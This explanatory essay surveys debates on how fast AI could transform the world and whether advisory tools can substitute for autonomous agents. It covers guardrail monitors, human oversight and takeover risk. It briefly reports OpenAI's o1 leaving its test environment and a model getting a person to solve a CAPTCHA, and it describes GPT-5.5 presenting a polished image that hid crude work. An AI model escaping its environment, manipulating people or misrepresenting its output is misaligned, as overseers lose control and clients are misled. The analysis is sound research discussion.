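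Christiano's argument does not require AI to be built from separate parts that firms trade. It still holds if each firm trains one broad model, provided that several firms can afford to and that each new model is only somewhat better than the last. But Hanson expected rivals to keep up because of that trade. Without it, gradualists have to rely on competition among a few rich firms, each of which has reason to keep its methods secret.

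### Secrets in a crowded industry

Yudkowsky believes that a small group could find a valuable secret even in a busy field. Christiano accepts that the Wright brothers knew some things others didn't. But he thinks it usually takes a lot of work to turn an idea into something valuable, and that larger rewards attract more people to do the work. The more people have already searched an area, the more effort it takes to do much better than they have. He regards this as an extremely strong regularity in large industries such as semiconductors and machine learning.

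Yudkowsky suggested that an AI system might hardly work until its developers learned of a particular trick, such as batch normalisation, which keeps the signals inside a neural network on a steady scale during training. Christiano replied that this happens all the time to individual projects but not to the best ones, which have already found the easy improvements.

Yudkowsky grants that inventions often need a lot of work, but objects that "a lot" may mean 20 or 200 people, since groups of core researchers often don't work well beyond about 50. To conclude that no small group can win, a gradualist must also show that the work costs something like $100 billion, that several parties will spend $10 billion first, and that the $10 billion will bring large benefits. Bensinger adds that even in a perfectly efficient market, prices would not reflect undiscovered facts, such as a method that nobody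 has thought of.

Karnofsky had the opposite worry. Start-ups constantly claim to be about to transform an industry, often with a plausible story about physics or engineering. If he gave the jump Yudkowsky describes more than a 5% chance, he didn't see how he could avoid giving as much to the claims of countless start-ups. He pointed out that Thiel, whose idea of secrets Yudkowsky was using, had backed many companies with ambitious plans for physical technology. Some had made money, but Karnofsky did not think any had come close to achieving its vision.

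Intelligence might still be unusually simple, as Byrnes believes. AI Impacts replies that jumps are rare even though people have invented many simple things. It would change its mind if it had strong reason to think both that intelligence is simple even compared with other inventions and that very simple inventions tend to cause jumps. Byrnes's argument from the small number of human genes is relevant only to the first.

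### Two surprises at once

Shulman argues that recursive self-improvement already makes AI likely to transform the world at about the time when it can take over AI research. In his view, a sudden jump from a decisive new idea would be a separate, very unlikely event, and it would have to come at just that time to have the effect Yudkowsky describes.

If the 24% figure applied to AI over 60 years, and a jump were equally likely in any year, the chance of one in a particular two-year period would be only 0.8%. A jump several years before that period would give everyone time to copy the idea, and a later one would be worth less because AI would already be advancing the field quickly.

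Bensinger thinks these are a single event. He sees general intelligence as one ability to reason about the physical world, which lets a system do both chemistry and AI research. The idea that made such a system possible would therefore set off self-improvement, so the timing would not be a coincidence. Shulman's argument is strong if developers can automate AI research by enlarging and refining today's systems. If automating it takes a new method instead, the calculation above is wrong because the two dates are the same.

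Christiano went further than Shulman in denying that self-improvement has a special starting point. He claimed that even GPT-3, after perhaps five person-years of engineering, could eventually have improved itself without limit if it had an endless supply of working computers. He said this might have taken billions of years, and that a better model would need less time. Richard Ngo, another participant, found the claim wild. He saw a large gap between sometimes having a new insight and running a process in which each improvement makes the next one easier.

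### Davidson's model of the final stretch

In a 2023 report for the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, Tom Davidson estimated how long developers will take to get from AI that could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks to AI that could automate all of them, with each task weighted by its economic value in 2020. "Readily" means that firms would profit from making the necessary changes and could finish them within a year if they prioritised them. Workers receive about half of the world's yearly output of $100 trillion, so AI at the 20% mark could add about $10 trillion a year.

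His model uses effective compute, which is training compute adjusted for the quality of the algorithms. For the largest training run, he multiplies software quality by operations per dollar and by dollars spent, so a tenfold increase in any of the three has the same effect. He estimates that software efficiency doubles every year, which would add 0.3 orders of magnitude to effective compute annually. If operations per dollar double every two and a half years, that adds another 0.12, and higher spending adds more.

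Davidson's best guess is that full automation needs 10,000 times as much effective compute as reaching the 20% mark, or four tenfold increases. With human investment alone, he expects 0.7 of a tenfold increase per year at first. This falls to 0.4 once the largest training run can no longer take a growing share of the world's chips. The average is about 0.5, so the four increases take eight years. He then makes the calculation more realistic in stages.

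| Version of the model | Years from 20% to 100% |
|---|---|
| Human investment only, simple calculation | 8 |
| With more of the bottlenecks on human investment | 12 |
| With AI speeding up research and the economy | 5 |
| Median over many combinations of inputs | 3 |

AI shortens the transition by speeding up AI research. Davidson estimates that automating 20% of the cognitive tasks in AI research makes progress about 1.3 times as fast, and automating 40% makes it about 1.8 times as fast. The median falls further when he varies the inputs, because some combinations make AGI fairly easy to train, which narrows the gap between the two marks, and others make AI research easier to automate than the rest of the economy. The transition takes 0.8 years or less in a tenth of his simulations and at least 12.5 years in another tenth.

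Gradual progress can be very quick. Davidson gave about a 15% chance that the transition would take less than a year even without any jump. A short transition also leaves little time for partial automation. The tasks in a job depend on one another, and firms normally take decades to reorganise work around a new technology. If they have only three years, an AI that can do 20% of the tasks may be worth much less in practice than in the model.

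The main weakness of Davidson's model is its assumption that some amount of computation would have been enough to train AGI with the methods of 2020, and that later ideas only reduce that amount. Yudkowsky and Byrnes reject this assumption, so the model cannot settle their disagreement with Christiano, though it can show how fast the transition might be if Christiano is right. Davidson recognised that the model leaves out some kinds of sudden progress, and he estimated a 10% chance that the transition takes about four months or less.

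The figure of 10,000 is also very uncertain. He considered anything from ten to 100 million plausible, which gives a range of two to 16 years in the simple calculation.

### What regulation can and cannot block

Yudkowsky's argument that officials will delay most uses of AI until the end is a serious objection to Christiano's forecast about world output. To double output, AI would have to add $100 trillion a year. Much of that would have to come from homes, transport, medical care and other things that people can't produce without permission. Davidson, whose views are much closer to Christiano's, also expects a long delay. He thinks businesses will take around ten years to go from using AI for 20% of economic tasks to using it for more than 95%, even if developers keep it under control. He gave about a 15% chance that AI would be adding less than $3 trillion a year when the first system able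 to disempower humanity appeared.

If AI companies earned $300 billion a year, that would equal 0.3% of world output, or about a tenth of a normal year's growth. Economists could easily miss it in the world total, yet it would pay for an enormous amount of research. Christiano thought the industry could reach a few hundred billion dollars by drawing on what companies already spend on technology research, which wouldn't require anyone to approve new houses or drugs.

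Yudkowsky conceded much of this in his discussion with Christiano. He could imagine the world having a far better Codex and a $100 billion AI companion industry within ten years. He also thought that Christiano's argument about competition required only hundreds of billions of dollars of investment, not trillions. That argument can therefore hold even if the forecast about world output is wrong.

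Yudkowsky can still reply, as he did with AlphaGo, that the money may be spent on the wrong things. Christiano's argument is also weaker if spending rises abruptly. He said his view would move closer to Yudkowsky's if the world had spent $100 billion on AI research in its entire history and then spent $1 trillion in a single year. The first company to spend on that scale would have no rival that had recently spent half as much.

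### Leaders with rivals close behind

Gradualists expect the firms with the most money and computing power to build the strongest systems, because they think progress takes many expensive steps. A new idea would give a firm a small lead, which competitors would reduce by copying the idea or finding it themselves. Based on the record of other technologies, Shulman expects the leader to be a few months to a few years ahead.

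The view implies predictions that could prove false. Christiano argued that if a system could end the world out of nowhere, products earning $100 billion a year should also come out of nowhere. He predicted that Codex's annual revenue would quickly reach some level below $10 million and then double each year. Yudkowsky said he would have no right to be very surprised if Codex stagnated for five years or took a massive leap within two. Growth much faster than annual doubling would prove Christiano's figures wrong, but it would be little evidence for the threshold view if each version earned somewhat more than the one before.

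Another of Christiano's forecasts, that Nvidia's margin on AI chips would shrink as the market grew, has gone badly. He estimated that Nvidia was selling the chips at ten times their cost, and Yudkowsky asked how a company could keep such a margin in a competitive industry. Christiano answered that the market had been too small to attract serious rivals. Five years later, Nvidia still dominates a vastly larger market. This shows that a lead can last when a great deal of money is at stake, but not that secrets decide such contests, because Nvidia's position rests on much more than one idea.

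Yudkowsky's example of someone without a close rival was Steve Jobs. He had heard that Jobs could not find a successor 90% as good as himself at any price. Shulman thought ordinary statistics explained this. If the job needs someone in the top 1% on each of four unrelated traits, only one person in 100 million qualifies, or about 80 people in the world. A firm that leads in chips, data, researchers and customers may have few close rivals for the same reason.

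A developer's lead in ability can grow large even if its lead in time stays the same. If AI takes a year to become twice as useful, a developer that is six months ahead has a system about 1.4 times as useful as its rivals'. If the doubling time shrinks to three months as AI takes over more of the research, the same six-month lead makes the system four times as useful, and rivals would have to be within six weeks of the leader to keep the difference at 1.4 times.

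## The view that narrow tools can do the work

Yudkowsky and Christiano disagree about how general agents will arrive, but both expect somebody to build them. Supporters of the narrow-tools view think people could get most of what they want from AI without such agents. They differ on what developers should leave out. Karnofsky would leave out the power to act, so the AI would only advise. Drexler's *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) divides the work among many limited services. Bengio and colleagues want a scientist AI with broad knowledge and no goals, and Aguirre objects mainly to systems that combine high autonomy, generality and intelligence. "Narrow" describes some of these proposals poorly, because Karnofsky's and Bengio's systems would both be very general.

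### Systems that advise and do not act

Karnofsky's tool works out the best action and reports it, along with the likely consequences and other options that scored well, but leaves the user to carry it out. Karnofsky pointed out that programmers can separate calculating from acting in nearly all existing software. Watson, the program that played the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, could just as easily have displayed its best answers with a score for each. Karnofsky thought, without much confidence, that an AGI would have the same separable steps, so its programmers could leave out the acting step.

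His proposed tool would be general and intelligent but not autonomous. He hoped it would even help researchers make agents safe, by letting them examine a proposed goal before giving it to an agent.

*Holden Karnofsky's Singularity Institute Objection 2*, a discussion page that reprints this part of his critique, includes his replies to people who argued that an AGI would have to be an agent. Some expected AGI to come from a program that rewrites itself. Karnofsky replied that a tool could go through a fixed number of rounds of improvement and then stop, which would produce a better tool. Others said an AI must act to gather data. He answered that a tool could treat its data as fixed and tell people what else it needed and why. People could stop reviewing a given kind of request once they had seen that it caused no trouble.

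That last answer describes a tool turning into an agent one approved step at a time. A systems administrator who commented on Karnofsky's critique called this the natural progression in his job. He writes a program that answers a question, and once its answers are reliable, he lets it act with as little human input as possible.

Karnofsky also considered that programmers might release an agent to get ahead of their rivals. He said anyone that reckless would also ignore safety theory, so the remedy was security measures to stop people from launching unsafe agents. This is reasonable, but it makes the safety of his proposal depend on enforcement as well as design.

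A user's approval also offers little protection if the user doesn't understand what the tool is proposing. A driver can check a suggested route against a map, but someone given a plan with thousands of steps may have no idea what most of them are for. One commenter expected most of the benefit of an AGI to come from plans like that. Another imagined a tool that reported only an invitation to press Enter for world peace. A tool's summary of its plan might also leave out a drawback that matters to people, or present the plan in the most attractive light.

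Armstrong (2014) adds in *Tools want to become agents* that the best plan may include the tool itself. Suppose a hospital asks a tool how to cut its costs. The tool may be the most capable resource the hospital owns, so the best plan could be to put it in charge of purchasing. The managers can refuse, but they would be rejecting the highest-scoring option.

Yudkowsky answered Karnofsky in *Reply to Holden on 'Tool AI'* (June 2012), where he called the proposed system a "non-self-modifying planning Oracle". According to the *Tool AI* entry on LessWrong, the forum where the debate took place, he listed several ways in which a tool would be about as hard to specify and make safe as an agent, and noted that few leading AGI thinkers were proposing one.

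Karnofsky later changed his mind about AI risk. In *Three Key Issues I've Changed My Mind About* (2016), he recalls having assumed that AI experts had strong reasons for being unconcerned, and that the difference between tools and agents seemed a likely one. As he got to know the experts better, he stopped believing they had such reasons, but this does not show that he stopped thinking tools were safer.

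He had also written that tool mode should be the default picture of how AGI will work. *Can we evaluate the tool versus agent AGI prediction* treats this as a fairly concrete forecast, and it looks half right so far. The first widely used language models answered questions and left the user to act, as he expected. Their developers then connected them to browsers, code and other software, and now sell them as agents. Developers can still withhold those connections, but the separation is weaker than the one he described because restoring them takes little work.

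### Many services in place of one mind

Drexler's report from the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford describes a world with what he calls comprehensive AI services. A service performs a task for a client, as translation software does, and the services become comprehensive when they cover nearly everything people want done, including the development of new services. The collection is then general and may be superintelligent, but it does not include a single system with broad abilities and goals of its own.

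Suppose a research team wants an antibiotic for a resistant infection. In a world of services, the work might go like this:

1. The team sets the aim, which is a molecule that blocks a certain bacterial enzyme, is safe to swallow and is cheap to make.
2. One service predicts the enzyme's shape and estimates how far the prediction may be wrong.
3. A design service proposes 10,000 molecules that might fit the enzyme.
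4. Services from competing suppliers estimate how toxic each molecule is and look for errors in one another's results. Fifty molecules pass.
5. A planning service works out how to make the fifty, and a robotic laboratory makes and tests them. Forty fail because they don't dissolve.
6. A development service uses these failures to train a new service that predicts whether a molecule will dissolve. The team checks it on unfamiliar molecules, and the design service runs again with the new filter.
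7. The team chooses a candidate, and doctors decide whether to try it in patients.

The sixth step makes the system general. Drexler equates general intelligence with the ability to develop new capabilities, so a collection of services is generally intelligent if it can produce a new service whenever a task requires one. None of the services in the example has to modify itself or pursue anything beyond its own task. The service that predicts the enzyme's shape, for example, can do so without any information about the goal of making a drug.

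AI research also consists of tasks, so services can take over more and more of it. Drexler considers this the most direct route to an intelligence explosion. One service might propose designs for neural networks, another might prepare training data, and a third might test the results. AI technology would improve faster and faster across many laboratories, with no agent rewriting its own code. He argues that people could guide and monitor this research from outside the main loop without slowing it down. The world he describes could therefore change as quickly as the ones Yudkowsky and Christiano describe.

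AI services could also be dangerous. Drexler's list of risks includes services that strengthen malicious users, that people find addictive, or that make it easier to build a dangerous general agent. He thinks such agents would offer no compelling value to people who already had comprehensive services, and that those people would be better able to deal with the agents.

The weak point is the links between the steps, where someone or something has to decide that the toxicity estimates need a second opinion, that poor solubility is the real problem, or that the project should stop. The services remain tools if the team makes these decisions. But if a coordinating program makes them, under a standing instruction to find an antibiotic, the whole arrangement is an agent even though none of its parts is, because it chooses and carries out actions towards a goal.

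Drexler argues that competition gives firms little incentive to hand over strategic decisions, and that human oversight adds value to design work. The antibiotic example supports him, because if the team's decisions take up one week of a ten-year project, removing the team would save only about 0.2% of the time. In other kinds of work, people take up much more of the time.

### What language models changed

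OpenAI published its paper on GPT-2 a month after Drexler's report came out. He reassessed the report after GPT-4 appeared in 2023, and found that his general model still fitted well, although the technology had developed very differently from how he had imagined. He had expected specialised systems to provide specialised services, but a single language model can translate, summarise, write code and answer medical questions.

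Drexler thinks general models make specialisation easier, because developers can turn one into a focused service with further training or a suitable prompt. The focused version is usually cheaper, more reliable and better at its task. He also sees language models as new evidence for an old claim that learning and acting are separable, since they learn a great deal about the world from text without acting in it.

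In 2019 he had argued that a single general agent would be more complex than a collection of services providing the same functions. He also conceded that language models, which put very broad abilities into one system, undercut that argument significantly but not decisively. He concluded that general agents might be easier to build than he had thought, and that somebody would probably build them despite their reduced value. He regards the models as having no goals, but accepts that they can readily play the part of a system that has them, including one that plans to conquer the world.

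The complexity argument matters because it was a reason to expect firms to choose services voluntarily. Suppose each service costs $1 million to build separately, while a general model costs $100 million to build and another $50,000 to adapt to each task. Fifty services would cost $50 million to build separately and $102.5 million with a general model, while 1,000 services would cost $1 billion separately and $150 million with a general model. The general model becomes cheaper at about 105 services, and the firm can also adapt it to tasks nobody has thought of yet.

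Aguirre notes that companies already distil large models into smaller, more specialised ones because the smaller ones run on cheaper hardware. Some narrow systems also take little compute to train from scratch. By his figures, AlphaFold needed about one hundred-thousandth of GPT-4's training compute. He also suggests an intermediate design, in which developers use half of a fixed amount of compute for general training and half for training on a narrower set of tasks. This could produce superhuman skill at those tasks, backed by near-human general ability.

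But a large model has to exist before a company can distil it. If each service in the antibiotic example were a cut-down version of one general model, the research team would have only narrow tools, but the supplier would still have the general model on its servers. This arrangement could keep general systems from acting freely in the world, but it would not stop anyone from building, misusing or stealing them.

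### Broad knowledge without goals

Bengio and colleagues accept that some systems will need broad knowledge, but propose building them without goals. Their "Scientist AI" has a world model, which generates theories to explain the data, and an inference machine, which uses those theories to give probabilistic answers to questions.

A simplified example shows how this could replace an agent in research. Suppose a drug has done well in early tests, and the system has two theories to explain this. It assigns a 70% probability to the theory that the drug works as intended, in which case a trial would succeed 60% of the time. It assigns 30% to the theory that contaminated samples produced the results, in which case a trial would succeed 5% of the time. The overall chance of success is 0.7 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.05, or 43.5%.

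Suppose a laboratory test comes out positive 90% of the time if the first theory is true and 10% of the time if the second is. A positive result would raise the probability of the first theory from 70% to about 95%, and a negative one would lower it to about 21%. The system can rank possible experiments by how much each is likely to reduce its uncertainty, and people can run the best one. Bengio and colleagues argue that scientific discovery therefore does not need agents trained by reinforcement learning, the method that rewards a system for reaching a goal.

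A system that only predicts may still influence events. If it forecast an election and many people believed it, the forecast might change the result, and a system rewarded for accuracy could learn to make forecasts that come true because people believe them. The paper proposes asking for predictions about an imagined world in which the system doesn't exist or has no effect, and keeping the training objective separate from the system's interactions with the real world.

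Bengio and colleagues expect the system to become safer with more computing power, because its training objective has a single best solution and more computing power should bring the system closer to it. They contrast this with experiments in which current models became more prone to deception as developers trained them with more computing power. However, they are comparing existing systems with a research plan. Any real version of the system will have limited computing power and will only approximate the best solution, so its safety depends on how it behaves when the approximation is poor.

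The proposal also uses the system as a guardrail for agents that other people build anyway. Before an agent acts, the guardrail estimates the probability that the action will cause harm and blocks it if the probability is too high. The acceptable level depends heavily on how often the agent acts. An agent that takes 10,000 actions a day, each with a one in 1,000 chance of causing serious harm, would cause an average of ten such harms a day. With a limit of one in a million, the average would be at most one every 100 days. The guardrail would therefore have to estimate very small probabilities accurately, including for situations unlike any in its training data.

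A Scientist AI would also be useful to people who want to cause harm, since they could ask it how. The philosopher Nick Bostrom pointed out that an "oracle", a system that only answers questions, could give its operator enormous power even if it worked exactly as intended. Bengio and colleagues suggest that a second copy of the system could withhold answers that would influence the world in unethical ways, but this safeguard works only if whoever controls the system leaves the second copy in place.

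### The case that tools turn into agents

The essayist Gwern makes the best-known objection to this view in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*. He argues that agents will outcompete tools because they make more money and learn better.

AI systems that act without a person earn more because people are slow. In high-frequency trading, where programs buy and sell in fractions of a second, if a person accounted for half the delay in each decision, better software could never make the firm trade more than twice as fast. The loss from keeping a person involved grows as the AI gets faster. The table shows a task whose result takes a person ten minutes to check.

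| AI's time on the task | Total time with the person | Gain in speed from removing the person |
|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 20 minutes | 2 times |
| 1 minute | 11 minutes | 11 times |
| 6 seconds | 10 minutes 6 seconds | 101 times |

People may also eventually make the results worse. In "advanced chess", where each player uses a chess program, grandmasters at first chose most of the moves themselves and used the program to catch blunders. Later they mainly chose among moves the program suggested. By about 2007, human errors increasingly decided games, including some as trivial as clicking on the wrong square. Gwern also expects customers to prefer agents for their convenience, since people who ask for directions want to reach a destination and would be happier if they didn't have to drive there.

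A system learns faster if it can choose what to learn from. Suppose a drug starts to work at some unknown dose between 0 and 1,000 milligrams, and researchers want to find that dose to within about a milligram. If they test doses at random, they will need about 1,000 tests. If they always test the midpoint of the remaining range, they need only ten, because halving 1,000 ten times leaves slightly less than one. Gwern finds the same advantage at every level of AI design. A system does better if it can choose which parts of an input to examine, how long to spend on a hard problem, which examples to train on, and how to design its own network.

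Gwern's main example is AlphaGo, which first learned to predict the moves in records of human games. This made it about as good as a professional. It became superhuman by playing against itself, which let it explore positions that weren't in the records. Human records also omit the worst mistakes, because experts avoid them, so a system trained only on such records may fail badly in unfamiliar situations. Gwern adds a short proof that an agent can always match a tool, because it can choose only to answer questions, provided it has had enough data to learn when acting doesn't help.

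Defenders of tools have good answers to much of the argument about learning. One reader who works in high-frequency trading replied that choosing training examples is very far from full autonomy, and that tuning a network's settings doesn't seem frightening either. The ten drug tests follow a fixed rule, and a researcher could approve each one. AlphaGo made millions of choices that nobody approved, but they were all moves on a simulated board. These examples show that making choices helps a system learn, but not that the finished product must pursue goals in the world.

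This view runs into difficulty when the work requires an AI to take actions. A developer who wants a model to be good at running a company's software has to let it practise on something similar, and the practice trains it to overcome obstacles. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, on the website If Anyone Builds It, argues that training recent language models to be effective tends to make them more driven, whether or not their developers want that. Its examples are OpenAI's o1, which got out of its test environment to repair a broken test, and another OpenAI model that came up with a way to get a person to solve a CAPTCHA, a puzzle meant to keep programs out. Neither model behaved like a narrow tool such as Google Maps, though two incidents don't establish how common such behaviour is.

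The argument about earnings is stronger, though it applies unevenly. Spreadsheets and word processors still operate only on their users' commands, and nobody has replaced them with versions that act on their own. Trading firms use some of the most autonomous software but restrict what it may do, because they don't want it to take risks they haven't chosen. The trader who answered Gwern expects autonomy to increase smoothly as systems prove capable and safe. Many products could fall between an adviser and an unrestricted agent. Speed also matters much less in drug trials than in financial markets.

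Supporters of narrow tools can't rely on the market to stop at a safe point. Gwern says that law and fear of disaster may slow the adoption of agents, but that the pressure to adopt them will always exist. If he is right, relying on narrow tools would require rules that firms can't escape by moving to another country.

### Three properties and two limits

Aguirre's proposal is the most detailed attempt at such rules. He would classify systems by whether they are strong in autonomy, generality and intelligence, and would set stricter requirements for systems that are strong in more of them. Developers of the riskier systems would have to present a safety case, a structured argument that the risk of major harm stays below an agreed level.

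| System | Requirements before training | Requirements before release |
|---|---|---|
| Weak in all three properties | None | None |
| Strong in one | None | Depend on risk and use; may include an approved safety case |
| Strong in two | Registration | Approved safety case and independent audits |
| Strong in all three | Official approval of a safety and security plan | Safety case that guarantees bounded risk, with proof of control and a shutdown switch that nobody can remove |
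| Above either computing limit | Prohibited | Prohibited |

On this scale a self-driving car is strong only in autonomy and GPT-4 only in generality. The essay calls for closing the gates to AGI, but the table does not ban a system merely for combining all three properties. The outright ban covers systems above the computing limits and would last until governments agreed to raise those limits. Aguirre sets them at 10²⁷ FLOP for training and 10²⁰ FLOP per second for running a system. In March 2025 no existing model had reached the training limit.

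Liability would discourage dangerous combinations before regulators were ready. The makers of systems strong in all three properties would be liable for any harm, even without proof of fault, and executives could be personally liable for gross negligence. A developer could escape this stricter liability by showing that its system was weak, narrow, passive or safe. Aguirre counts a system as passive only if it would remain so after modest changes. This deals with the main weakness in Karnofsky's distinction, because a chatbot that anyone could turn into an agent with a few lines of code would not qualify.

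The training total also includes any larger model whose outputs the developer used, so a company couldn't avoid the limit by training a giant model and distilling it into a small one.

Aguirre admits that computing power is a rough measure of capability, which is a rough measure of risk. He writes that unless the limit is quite low, it probably won't prevent an AGI capable of serious harm. The limit would also have to keep falling. In image recognition, developers have needed about 2.5 times less computation each year to reach a given level of performance. If the same were true of the most capable systems, developers could match a 10²⁷ FLOP model with about 4 × 10²⁶ FLOP after one year and about 10²⁵ after five. To keep the same systems out of reach, a government would have to cut its limit to about a hundredth of its original level in those five years.

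He also concedes that greatly increasing one of these properties tends to increase the others, and that it may be difficult to make a very general and capable system that nobody can easily turn into an agent. He suggests training systems to plan only a short way ahead, or to avoid questions about what to do. Narrow tasks can also require broad knowledge. A self-driving car, for example, needs to understand a great deal about the world before it is reliable enough to be safe.

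Aguirre thinks people would lose surprisingly little by stopping at tools. He quotes the economist Michael Webb, who thought that models the size of GPT-4 could support 20 or 30 years of incredible economic growth if developers kept refining them and never built anything larger. Aguirre accepts that cures for some diseases would come later, and calls this a real loss. He answers that humanity can still build AGI after it has learned to do so safely, but may not be able to recover from building it too soon. This is a strong argument for waiting if the wait can end, though it offers less to people who are already ill.

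### Where the law draws the line

Existing law is less ambitious, but it has had to define "general". The European Union's AI Act defines a general-purpose model as one that displays significant generality and can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks. In July 2025 the European Commission issued guidelines with a more practical test for developers. A model is presumed to be general-purpose if its training used more than 10²³ FLOP and it can generate language, or turn text into images or video. The Commission chose that figure because it is roughly the amount of compute developers use to train a billion-parameter model on a large amount of data.

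Under the guidelines, a model that passes the test is still outside the category if it can do only a narrow set of tasks, and one that fails the test may be inside it if it is unusually versatile. The Commission's examples of excluded models include one trained with 10²⁴ FLOP to transcribe speech. It produces text, and its training used ten times the threshold amount of computation, but transcription is the only task it does well. Models built only to play chess or simulate the weather are also excluded.

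The European threshold is 10,000 times lower than Aguirre's limit because it only determines which developers must document their models and meet related duties, and does not prohibit anything. Once a general-purpose model's training compute exceeds 10²⁵ FLOP, the Act presumes that the model poses a systemic risk and adds stricter duties. Narrow models can also fall under the Act, since separate rules cover high-risk uses such as medical devices, whatever kind of model they contain.

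California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, signed in September 2025, applies only to foundation models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. It defines a foundation model as one trained on broad data, designed for general output and adaptable to a wide range of tasks, so a narrow system such as a chess program would be exempt whatever its size.

A very large model that did nothing but design viruses would still be narrow. Aguirre says in a footnote that an expert virology system should probably face stricter scrutiny than its place in his table implies, even if it is narrow and passive.

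## What incomplete general systems have earned

The AI systems that earn the most money, such as GPT-5 and Claude, are nearly but not fully general. Their sales are therefore a test of the threshold view's claim that incomplete systems are worth little.

### Ten abilities, one of them absent

In *A Definition of AGI*, Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025) measured how far two models fell short of a well-educated adult. They adapted human tests for ten broad abilities from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which psychologists built from more than a century of intelligence testing. Each ability is worth ten points, and a system that scored all 100 would count as AGI.

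| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| Reasoning about new problems | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Storing long-term memories | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4 | 4 |
| Vision | 0 | 4 |
| Hearing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27 | 57 |

GPT-5 more than doubled GPT-4's total score but still scored nothing for storing long-term memories, so it had to be given the background to a job again in every conversation. Users work around this by giving a model a lot of text at once, such as a company's entire codebase. Hendrycks and colleagues consider this workaround inefficient, expensive and inadequate for tasks that need weeks of accumulated context. But customers may not care how a model gets the information if the price is acceptable, so a system can earn money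 from work that seems to require an ability it lacks.

*A Definition of AGI* adds the ten scores, and *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) objects that addition lets excellence in one ability conceal the complete absence of another. Multiplying the scores and taking the tenth root instead would give GPT-5 a zero, because it scored zero for long-term memory. A single point for long-term memory would raise that result to about 49 out of 100, but would raise the sum only from 57 to 58. People who hold the threshold view expect the value of AI to behave like the product, while gradualists expect it to behave more like the sum.

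Hendrycks and colleagues agree that a system with 90 points and no long-term memory would be severely limited. They also say that their score does not directly predict automation, and that a product without general intelligence, such as the iPhone, can earn billions. The project's website lists scores only for GPT-4 and GPT-5, so they don't cover the models of 2026.

### Work that a client would accept

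The Remote Labor Index (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) measures finished work and has newer results. It contains 240 projects that professionals, mostly freelancers on the online marketplace Upwork, had already completed. The projects include architecture, product design, animation and data analysis. The median project took a person 11.5 hours and cost $200, but a few large ones raise the averages to about 29 hours and $633.

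An AI agent receives the client's brief and files and produces its own version. Human judges compare it with the professional's and decide whether a reasonable client would accept it. The index measures the share of projects on which the AI's work is at least as good as the professional's.

When the index appeared in October 2025, the best agent completed 2.5% of its projects. By July 2026 Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 had reached 15.8%, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. In the 10 November ranking, reported in Welingelichte Kringen's *Gaat AI al het thuiswerk overnemen?* (2026), Claude Fable 5.2 completed 41.3%. The next two models, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, completed about 21% each, so the latest jump depends on one model.

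Part of the rise since 2025 comes from better equipment. By July each agent had a computer with more than 30 professional programs, up to 24 hours for each project, and a second agent that criticised its work and sent it back for revision.

In the July results, a model's success rate did not fall on projects that had taken people longer. In minutes, models finished some coding and digital art that would take a person hours, but they could not transcribe music, which a skilled professional does quickly. In the job with 20 steps, the missing step may therefore be any of them, and the customer may not know in advance which.

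An AI that succeeds on 41% of projects may still save a client nothing if attempts are expensive. Suppose an attempt costs $150, the most that the Center for AI Safety let Fable 5 spend on a project in July, and the client hires a freelancer whenever the attempt fails. For a $200 project, trying the AI first costs an average of 150 + 0.587 × 200, or about $267, which is more than hiring the freelancer directly. For a $633 project, it costs about $520, a saving of 18%. The AI is worth trying only when the freelancer charges more than 150 ÷ 0.413, or about $363. If an attempt cost $15, that threshold would fall to about $36. Falling prices would therefore lead clients to use AI on more and more projects, as gradualists expect, even if its abilities stayed the same.

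This calculation leaves out the time the client spends checking the work. The Center for AI Safety built an automated judge that passed 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, while human judges had passed only 6.3%. In one project, GPT-5.5 used an image generator to make an attractive picture of a bathroom, and a client would notice this only by opening the crude 3D model supplied with it.

A perfect score would still not mean that AI could replace freelancers, because Mazeika and colleagues excluded projects that require conversation with a client. *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026) also points out that the tasks are unusually well defined and self-contained. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) tested models on work that their research organisation, Epoch AI, does regularly, such as graphic design and planning research projects. The best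 two, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, scored an average of 65% against the standards Epoch applies to its staff. These systems are plainly incomplete, though much less so than they were a year earlier.

### Sales and losses

AI companies usually state their revenue as a run rate, which is recent revenue scaled up to a full year. A run rate of $81 billion means sales of about $6.75 billion a month. Run rate is not a standard accounting measure, and companies define it differently, as Augment's *Anthropic's S-1* notes.

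The earliest Anthropic figures below come from the investment firm InterCapital (2026), which drew on company and press sources. Augment attributes the February and May 2026 figures to Anthropic, and the latest two come from NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Run-Rate Revenue Jumps $10B To $81B*, which takes them from the company's disclosures before its share sale. OpenAI's 2024 and 2025 figures come from Sherwood News's *OpenAI's ARR reached over $20 billion in 2025, CFO says* (2026), its October figure from Landymore's *OpenAI Is Sustaining Enormous Losses* (2026), and its last figure from EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s Annualized Revenue Holds at About $50 Billion Through November* (2026).

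| Company | Date | Run rate | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | January 2024 | $87 million | Compilation |
| Anthropic | End of 2024 | $1 billion | Compilation |
| Anthropic | End of 2025 | $9 billion | Compilation |
| Anthropic | February 2026 | $14 billion | Company statement |
| Anthropic | May 2026 | $47 billion | Company statement |
| Anthropic | End of September 2026 | $71 billion | Company disclosure |
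| Anthropic | End of October 2026 | $81 billion | Company disclosure |
| OpenAI | 2024 | $6 billion | Company's finance chief |
| OpenAI | 2025 | Over $20 billion | Company's finance chief |
| OpenAI | October 2026 | About $50 billion | Company statement |
| OpenAI | End of November 2026 | About $50 billion | Press report |

OpenAI's figures call for some caution, because the $50 billion it reported in October was $20 billion less than it had told investors a month before. The two companies' figures are also hard to compare. Anthropic reports gross revenue, which makes its sales look larger than those of companies that report net revenue, according to Futurum's *Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch* (2026). If a customer pays $100 for Claude through a cloud company that keeps $20, Anthropic records $100 under gross accounting but would record $80 under net accounting.

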